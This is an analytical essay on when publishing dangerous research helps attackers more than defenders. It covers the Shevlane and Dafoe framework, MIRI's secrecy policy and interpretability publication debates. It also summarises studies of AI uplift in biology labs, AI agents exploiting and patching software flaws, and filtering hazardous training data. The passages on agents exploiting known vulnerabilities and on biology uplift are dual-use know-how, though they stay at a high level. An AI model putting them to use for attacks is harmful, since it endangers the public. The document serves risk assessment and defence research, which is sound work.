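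Cottier wants the leading developers to publish less, because he thinks slower diffusion would leave fewer companies competing to build very powerful AI. But he estimates that GPT-3's success would have become common knowledge within about six months anyway, and if so, keeping the papers secret would have delayed diffusion by only about that long. Such a delay is still useful if people spend it fixing weaknesses or preparing defences, and less useful otherwise. It can also do harm, because outsiders are less likely to find out if the few developers who hold the capability are careless or abuse it.

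## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Keeping a result private for a few months keeps it from attackers, but also from people who could use it to build protections. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a framework for weighing these two effects. It covers deliberate misuse and the defences against it, but not other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A publication could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still do more good than harm.

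### What decides which side gains

Publishing knowledge makes no difference to people who would have had it anyway. Researchers usually make this argument about attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to defenders too. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so they may already know about a threat that a paper describes. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government's propaganda unit may be able to build its own language model, but many smaller groups can't.

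Both sides also have to absorb the knowledge and apply it, which may take a lot of skill or equipment. Sometimes knowledge meant for one side helps the other. A program that detects machine-written text, for example, lets a spammer check which messages will get through. Other knowledge is useful to only one side. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge could help someone make a nuclear weapon, but it wouldn't help anyone build a bunker to survive one.

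The remaining factors concern only the defenders. One is whether publication leads more people to work on a solution. Publication may not do this well in AI security, where *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that current incentives favour work on attacks over work on defences. The paper accepts that in some subfields researchers still have to understand the main threats before they can defend against them, so more papers on defence wouldn't necessarily improve security there. But it argues that in others the main threats are already known and the hard part is now stopping them.

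A solution also has to exist. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of a system's basic design. Detecting an attack helps only if detection is enough to stop or deter it. Even a good solution has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, whereas a new kind of lock protects only the buildings whose owners pay to install it.

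### An illustration with invented numbers

Shevlane and Dafoe don't put numbers on these factors. The following formula is only an illustration of how they combine:

effect on one side = people on that side × chance they lacked the knowledge × chance they can use it × effect of each use

The last term is the harm that each attacker causes or each defender prevents. How much a defender can prevent depends on whether a solution exists and how far it spreads. Suppose researchers publish two flaws. A software update can fix one, but nobody can fix the other, so defenders can only warn people about it.

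| Group | People | Chance they lacked the knowledge | Chance they can use it | Effect of each use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, either flaw | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 100 |
| Defenders, fixable flaw | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 400 |
| Defenders, unfixable flaw | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |

Publishing the fixable flaw adds 100 units of harm and prevents 400, a net benefit of 300. Publication can prevent more harm than it adds because the update also stops attackers who already knew about the flaw. Publishing the unfixable flaw also adds 100 units but prevents only 25, a net harm of 75.

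Suppose AI reading tools raise the attackers' chance of using the knowledge from 0.1 to 0.2 and the defenders' chance from 0.5 to 0.8. The net benefit of publishing the fixable flaw then grows to 440 (640 prevented minus 200 added), and the net harm of publishing the unfixable one grows to 160 (200 added minus 40 prevented).

A larger change could reverse the result for the fixable flaw. Better tools can at most double the defenders' chance, which started at 0.5, but they could raise the attackers' chance tenfold. If the defenders' chance is 0.8, publishing even the fixable flaw does more harm than good once the attackers' chance passes 0.64.

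Reading tools raise these chances only when a lack of understanding was the obstacle. The formula also assumes that each additional defender prevents the same amount of harm, but one defender's good update may make the others' work unnecessary.

### Why disclosing software flaws often favours defence

Programmers can often write a fix for a software flaw within weeks. The fix can remove the flaw completely and reach most users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable case for disclosing software flaws, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix.

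AI agents now write both attacks and patches, and they aren't always better at patching. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of the flaws and patched 178. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and patched 120. The older GPT-5.3-Codex patched more than it exploited, 175 to 161, but that difference could be due to chance.

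The researchers also built five tests around flaws for which nobody had published a solution. The average repair score was higher than the attack score in two of them and lower in three. The scores aren't fully comparable, because a repair also had to keep the program working. Giving defenders hints about where the flaw was in the code raised repair scores in three of the five tests and made no difference in the other two.

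The researchers looked at 524 cases in which a repair had stopped the original attack, and in 92 of them a different attack succeeded. Some of these repairs may have been unfinished, so the rate for final patches could be lower. Still, the case for disclosure assumes that a patch fully fixes the vulnerability, and a hasty AI-written patch may fix only part of it.

Heldt and colleagues tested agents working alone, so their results don't show how much AI helps human attackers or defenders. The study also didn't measure how quickly people install patches. But if agents get better at finding and attacking undisclosed flaws, attackers will depend less on publication, and keeping a flaw secret will protect users less.

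### Why AI research may be different

When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, both sides of the debate borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who copied GPT-2, objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while software researchers often wait only about a month.

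A team at the University of Washington used similar arguments when it released Grover, a model designed to write fake news. The researchers thought that malicious people could easily build their own version and that studying the attack would help others prepare defences. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's caution, saying such models weren't dangerous. He later said they were dangerous, but that this was a reason to publish them so that researchers could find protections.

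Shevlane and Dafoe object that these arguments depend on a fix being available. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The scam worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that a software update cannot remove. Warning people to trust voices less may also make them doubt genuine calls.

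Programs that detect AI-generated material may help, but attackers can adapt to them. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that its detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Detectors may also be impractical. For example, checking telephone calls for synthetic voices could require surveillance of private conversations and would sometimes flag genuine callers.

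Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that defenders may already have the knowledge. If the threat is fake accounts on Facebook, the company's own researchers are probably more likely than attackers to discover a relevant method independently, so publishing it would mainly inform attackers. They tentatively conclude that publication helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

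Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often this happens. "AI research" also covers very different kinds of knowledge. A weakness in a closed model's safeguards is like a flaw in a website, while the same weakness in an open-weight model is more like a faulty lock, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. A researcher who finds a weakness in both kinds of model may therefore have good reason to tell the developers immediately but wait before telling the public.

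A paper's own results can also be a poor guide to the risk of publishing it. Some people thought GPT-2 would be of little use for propaganda because users couldn't easily steer what it wrote, but later models, including Grover, let users control the text with details such as a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to. That is sensible for a major new method, but applied strictly it could justify withholding almost any paper, since nearly all research leads to further work.

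### Where defences are slow or expensive

In biology, a defence may take years to develop or never arrive. Researchers have worked on a vaccine for HIV for decades without success. If a paper shows how to make a dangerous virus and nobody can develop a treatment quickly, publishing the paper gives defenders little to act on. The case for publication is stronger if researchers could develop a treatment in a reasonable time.

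Proving that a weakness exists is also riskier in biology than in software. A security researcher can demonstrate a software flaw on a test computer, but *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in DNA order screening not to prove it by making something harmful. Doing so could be a crime, and a successful demonstration would spread more dangerous knowledge than a theoretical warning.

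Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They also point out that research meant to strengthen defences can help attackers. Most biology papers don't describe anything close to a weapon, so neither point means that biologists should stop publishing. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues recommend trying to anticipate the danger before doing an experiment, comparing how much the result would help attackers and defenders, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages malicious people.

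The same problem arises outside biology. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. He wrote that no simple countermeasure fully solved the problem except giving up master keys, which help people manage large buildings. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the flaw. He was used to computer security, where disclosure usually leads to a fix, but fixing a flaw in locks can mean replacing them.

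### When a warning tells attackers where to look

A warning can be dangerous even if it contains no new technical information. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. If experts talk constantly about viral attacks, he suggests, an adversary may decide that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. In the formula, the warning increases the number of attackers, because people who had never considered the method start looking into it.

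The best-known evidence for this comes from al-Qaeda. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the group's military chief that they had noticed biological and chemical weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with constant public warnings about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. A journalist found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American invasion in 2001. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had less reason to exaggerate than in a public statement.

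Al-Zawahiri didn't say which warnings he meant. One guess, mentioned by Pita and Gunaratna, is a 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, the American defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. According to an unconfirmed story, a photograph of Cohen with the bag turned up in Afghanistan.

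George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. If he was right, a real attack drew al-Qaeda's attention before Cohen's warning did. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, a manuscript by a purported member of al-Qaeda's leadership council suggests that the group first wanted weapons of mass destruction to deter the United States and considered nuclear weapons the most convincing deterrent.

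Both explanations could be true. Al-Qaeda could have wanted powerful weapons for its own reasons, and public warnings could have persuaded it that biological and chemical ones were easy to make. Bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, the year before al-Zawahiri's message. The message is therefore better evidence that warnings affected which weapons the group pursued than that they made it want weapons of mass destruction.

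The programme also failed. It started in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory after the United States invaded Afghanistan. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, killed only 13 people in the Tokyo attack. Peter Bergen, who recounts this history in CTC Sentinel (2026), concludes that the barriers were too high for terrorists to build true weapons of mass destruction. He thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower them. If they do, drawing attention to a weapon will become more dangerous, because more of the people who notice it will be able to build it.

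People also cite Japan's biological weapons programme before and during the Second World War. Modern Diplomacy's *Weak Biological Weapons Regulations During World War II* (2023) says the programme's leader, Ishii Shiro, took inspiration from a study of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The dates are consistent with this, since *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* describes a laboratory that the army set up on Ishii's initiative in 1932. But they don't show what motivated him, and the claim about his motive comes from a weak secondary source. The al-Qaeda message is much stronger evidence because one of the people involved wrote it at the time.

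The historical evidence therefore shows that attention hazards can be real, but not that they are common or have caused many deaths. Staying silent can also do harm, because defenders may not prepare for a threat that nobody has told them about. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is more useful when a technology has many hidden weaknesses than when there is one obvious way to misuse it. Defenders learn little from a public warning about an obvious misuse, but it may still give the idea to an attacker who hasn't thought of it.

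### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

People can do harm with published research without meaning to, and Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could also cover those who use a technology carelessly. Some AI safety researchers worry that their own discoveries will help developers build more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. Here the "attackers" are careless or competitive developers, and the "defenders" are researchers working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

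In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies this problem, announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. Under this policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default", results stayed inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under Nate Soares's name, explains why.

One reason was that MIRI couldn't predict where its ideas might lead. Soares considered whether its research was more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, which shows how large the errors could be but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's research was like that, it would be best to share it widely. But probability theory turned out to be central to the discovery of modern machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were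 more like that, publishing them could help developers build powerful systems sooner.

Another reason was that secrecy seemed to help the researchers think. Soares reported that some of them avoided promising ideas because they would first have to work out whether those ideas were dangerous. They said they could think more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. These are the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI didn't compare how much they discovered with and without secrecy.

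MIRI also argued that its early ideas weren't useful to others yet. Soares compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his electrical discoveries in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He thought other scientists could wait for the equations. This means secrecy deprives other scientists of less, but it also prevents less harm, since capability researchers would have trouble using half-finished ideas too. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the rare insight that is clear enough for others to use.

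Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get advice from outsiders, and it would help other safety researchers less. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI kept a result private, the more likely someone else was to discover it independently. That would waste effort and mean that secrecy had only delayed others in learning the result.

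By 2024 MIRI was shifting its focus to policy and outreach, a change readers discussed in comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI could have done so for reasons other than a failure of secrecy. Outsiders can't easily judge whether secrecy worked, since they can't see most of the research it protected. Any policy of secrecy has this problem, because the people who keep the secrets also decide whether keeping them was worth it.

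### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability researchers face a similar decision, but their work is much closer to the models that companies use. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether discoveries about how models work inside could improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety. They concluded that there was no general answer, and recommended publishing most work openly but first showing a small group of trusted people the results most likely to improve capabilities.

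H3, a new design for language models, helped prompt their discussion. Its creators had drawn on interpretability research into induction heads, parts of a model that detect a repeated pattern and predict that it will continue. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan later wrote that as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models. But he didn't take this as proof that publishing was safe. So few new designs of any kind last that a handful of failures is weak evidence, and a single design that did last could have a large effect.

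Others think interpretability has already improved models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the study of attention in language models has led to many fundamental improvements. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since that essay counts informal experiments by people trying to improve a model as interpretability, while Chan's comment was about advances whose creators credited earlier interpretability work. Anyone who uses the broader definition will find more benefits from interpretability and also more reason to worry about publishing it.

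People who favour openness point out that far more researchers work on making AI capable than on interpretability. Publishing a discovery can therefore help interpretability proportionally more. It can also attract scientists who would otherwise have worked on capabilities. One commenter, who had students at the University of Melbourne, argued that such people will publish something anyway, so it is better if they publish interpretability research.

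James Payor, who favours restraint, replied that capability researchers use up whatever understanding safety researchers gain. Once capability researchers understand a model better, they build a larger or more complicated one, and the safety researchers have to start again. A contributor named Lucius argued that if researchers understood a model well enough to make it safe, they would probably also know how to make it more capable. He thought current interpretability was harmless mainly because it was still too weak to help much with either.

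In response, the writer 1a3orn, who supports openness, compares interpretability to the free programming libraries that became useful because thousands of people reported faults and made small improvements. On this view, keeping interpretability tools private would stop them from becoming good. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Payor doubts that this would be enough. He agrees that better-understood parts help, but warns that someone could assemble them into a powerful system that nobody understands as a whole.

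Openness also lets researchers catch mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. The conflict might have gone unnoticed if just one of the first two teams had shared its work, and only with a few colleagues. A company that relied on the wrong explanation could then have been too confident that its model was safe.

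Those who want restraint reply that researchers can check one another's work within a closed community. Soares said if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large group of interpretability researchers who shared their work freely with each other and promised not to use it to make AI more capable. Nobody has shown how to do this on a large scale. When asked how such sharing would work, Payor said he mostly meant keeping results within a single research group, and that he had no good answer for independent researchers. Secrecy also does little if the group belongs to a company that builds frontier models, because the company can still use the results.

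The case for openness seems stronger for most interpretability research, because the benefits of letting others check the work and attracting new researchers are fairly clear, while the known gains in capability are disputed. But this judgement applies to ordinary results, and Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a few exceptional discoveries probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. Publishing five minor results safely is therefore little evidence that publishing a major one would also be safe. Publication also cannot be undone, which is a good reason to wait when a result would clearly make models more capable or would expose a weakness that nobody can fix.

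Two contributors to Hobbhahn and Chan's discussion thought researchers should consider the danger well before deciding whether to publish. Stephen Casper wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda, who created the TransformerLens library, agreed that the choice of research matters more than the decision to publish. He also told newcomers not to worry too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce a good result, let alone a dangerous one.

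## Experiments on whether access to knowledge makes harmful tasks easier

The case for withholding a dangerous result assumes that the result would help attackers. Researchers can test this by giving a source of help to some people or programs and not to others. In most of the well-known trials, everyone has the internet and only some people also have an AI model. Both groups can read the same published research, so these trials measure how much the model adds to it. Other experiments supply or withhold a published description, for instance of a software flaw, or remove hazardous text from a model's training data. Only these experiments vary access to published knowledge, and the main examples test AI systems rather than people.

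These experiments use safe substitutes for real attacks. Biologists choose harmless tasks that need similar skills, and security researchers attack copies of programs on their own computers. Even a good experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about misuse.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

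Participants had access to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

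Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

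The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have found no significant difference even if AI had doubled them.

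The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which was not part of their original plan. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 novices would succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with it, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at least a little is 85.5%.

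Hong and colleagues argue that the upper limit of this estimate probably rules out an average effect larger than about 2.6 times. But the limit applies to models from mid-2025, used by novices who had received four hours of training in using them. An average can also hide a larger effect on one task, and the interval doesn't cover steps that the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials.

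The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This was one of several comparisons, so a single P value below 0.05 is only modest evidence. But people with AI also succeeded about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an article by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes this as a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance.

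Even a much larger effect in the laboratory might not raise the danger by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it reflects the fact that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

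An earlier pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), also weakly suggests a benefit. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups that small, chance could easily explain the difference. Experts also helped people who got stuck. The totals after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper gives three successes in the internet group but reports only one on the first attempt and one on the second.

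No randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the best evidence about practical work comes from studies of models that are more than a year old.

### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on in writing. Both groups in the Hong trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which makes sense if watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. An early version of the Los Alamos study used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

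But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder. There the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, even though this is knowledge that can be written down. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

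Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and reached a similar conclusion. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They report that newer models give more accurate advice, including in a case where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong DNA fragments. Companies can fix bad advice by building better models, so if it was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models could find a larger effect. But accurate advice doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory, and only a new trial could show how much difference it makes.

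Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic skills. The unexpectedly high success rate for growing cells gives this argument some support. But about 94% of the participants failed to complete the whole sequence despite having eight weeks, free materials and a working laboratory, which counts against taking the argument too far.

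The participants may also have used the models badly. For example, about 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Trained biologists might gain more from the same model, but neither laboratory trial included them.

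### Larger gains on written tasks

AI helped novices much more when the work was done on paper or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and only the internet. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, worked on longer problems either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

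AI raised the average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the accuracy with AI and p₀ the accuracy without it. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large effect, but novices with AI got more than four out of five questions wrong.

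The average covers very different results:

| Test | Novices with the internet | Novices with AI | Experts with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One programming task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

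Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison less fair. The same ten novices answered all the written questions, so a few people who were unusually good or bad at using AI could have affected the results a lot.

In many cases, the models did better alone than novices did with their help. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in 2025 that o3 answered 43.8% of the virology troubleshooting questions correctly, far more than the novices with AI in the table. The Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models in 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices often relied on the models too little. A novice who copied every answer would have scored higher on these tests, but doing so could have ruined an experiment in the Hong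 trial, where the models' advice on DNA was often wrong.

The long virology problem is the most relevant to publication, because both groups received the scientific paper it was based on. AI gave no advantage there. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people who had the paper didn't need to search for the right source and only had to interpret it. If so, a published description and an AI model are partly substitutes, so a person who already has the right paper gains less from the model. But the test was flawed, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

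The experiment also can't show how much the paper helped, because everyone had access to it. A direct test would divide people into four groups that received the paper, an AI model, both or neither. Researchers could then measure the effect of each and check whether the model helps less when people already have the paper. None of the trials described here used this design, although it would show how much publication helps much better than another comparison between AI and the internet.

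### Why written and laboratory results differ

Unlike a written test, which scores an answer, a laboratory project fails if any essential step fails. Suppose a hypothetical project has three steps, at which a novice succeeds 80%, 50% and 15% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.15, or 6%. An AI model that raises success at the first step to 95% increases that chance only to about 7%. To have a large effect, the model must help with the hardest step. In the Hong trial, AI seems to have helped more with starting tasks and growing cells than with the difficult steps that followed.

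Tests are also easier for the model than helping a novice, because experts write the questions in precise language and include the relevant details. A novice whose cells are dying may not notice the detail that matters, and can't judge whether the model's answer makes sense. A researcher who co-authored the Hong trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that the trial was run because models had begun to beat biologists on tests, but nobody knew whether novices could use that knowledge to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

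The gap may also be smaller than the headline results suggest. The laboratory trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, so a benefit of, say, 50% would fit both its results and the much larger gains on written tests. It would still be a mistake to treat written scores as a measure of practical ability. They are better evidence about tasks people do entirely on a computer, including most attacks on software.

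### Giving AI agents a published description

Computer security offers the most direct test of how much a published description helps an attacker. When someone discloses a software flaw, a public database usually describes it. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave an AI agent built on GPT-4 the descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it successfully attacked 13 (87%). Without the descriptions, it succeeded with only one (7%). The sample is small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

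The descriptions helped only systems that could act on them. Fang and colleagues gave the same descriptions to GPT-3.5 and several open-weight models, and none could exploit any of the flaws. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that publication helps those who can apply a result but could not discover it. GPT-4 was in that position in 2024, but a much stronger model might find the flaws without a description.

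The result is old, and the advantage from a description may have changed since. The 2026 experiments by Heldt and colleagues instead varied the information given to defenders. Hints about a flaw's location helped with repairs in some tests but not in others. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because a hint about location gives less information than a full description, and repairing a program is a different task from attacking it.

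Extra information helped even less consistently in biology. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents that operate specialised software for studying and designing proteins. This software normally requires expertise, so an agent that can run it might let a novice use it. The researchers wrote instructions with increasing biological detail to imitate increasingly knowledgeable users.

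More detail generally helped when the agents redesigned a harmless fluorescent protein. On a similar task with a protein from the influenza virus, many models did worse as the detail increased. Lee and colleagues think the added facts didn't address the agents' mistakes, which often involved handling data or running the software without supervision. Many of the closed models also refused tasks that involved viruses, so the study is weaker evidence of what those models could do without safeguards.

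These experiments suggest that a description helps most when it contains what the reader is missing. An agent can learn from an entry in a flaw database what to attack, which is hard to find out alone, but facts about a protein do little for an agent that can't get the software to run. The same probably applies to people, though these experiments didn't test them. The length or technical level of a publication is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help an attacker.

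### Removing hazardous text from training data

Researchers can also test how much certain knowledge matters by withholding it from a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of the models, they first filtered the training text to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to find possible documents, and in one version of the filter they used a second program to select which of these to remove. They kept the rest of the training text, which let them compare otherwise similar models trained with and without the hazardous documents.

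The filtered models scored close to guessing on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, as a malicious user of an open-weight model might. The filtered models were much harder to teach this material than models that had received safety training only at the end. This suggests that safety training mostly hides dangerous knowledge that is still in the model, whereas filtering keeps much of it out.

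However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. A person who gives such a model the right paper, or connects it to a search engine, can therefore get around much of the protection. As long as the text remains public, filtering mainly protects against people who don't know what to look for.

The models were also very small by 2026 standards. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has more than 200 times as many parameters, and a model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless biology that the filter left in. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. They also measured answers to questions, not what a person could do with the answers, and the two can differ greatly, as they did in the Hong trial.

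### What developers find when they test their own models

Developers run similar tests before they release a model, and the results affect which safeguards they use. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies, including Anthropic, released models with extra protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. The Hong trial appeared the following year, but its interval is also too wide to settle whether models give such help.

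Some of the 2026 results are more definite. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests in which biologists with doctorates worked on written protocols and plans. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. Experts can therefore gain from AI too, at least in written work. Their gains may matter more than those of novices, who are the usual worry, because people who already have the training and equipment have fewer obstacles left.

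The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer of a model called Beam, relies partly on tests without human participants. Beam correctly answered 61% of 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, the highest score of 13 models. The lowest-scoring model got 48.3%, still above the experts' 31%. The report warns that the virology test it used measures knowledge and troubleshooting, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack from start to finish. Because every leading model now outscores the experts, these tests no longer show where the remaining obstacles are, so they are of little use for judging which models are dangerous.

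Developers choose the tasks, the participants and the threshold when they test products they want to sell. Outsiders can't easily check the results, since the tasks are often kept secret to protect dangerous details and to stop models from learning the answers. Developers' human trials have also often been tiny, and Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with only eight to ten participants. The findings may still be correct. A finding that a model is dangerous is more credible than a finding that it is safe, because companies have less reason to exaggerate danger, although some may like to advertise how powerful their models are.

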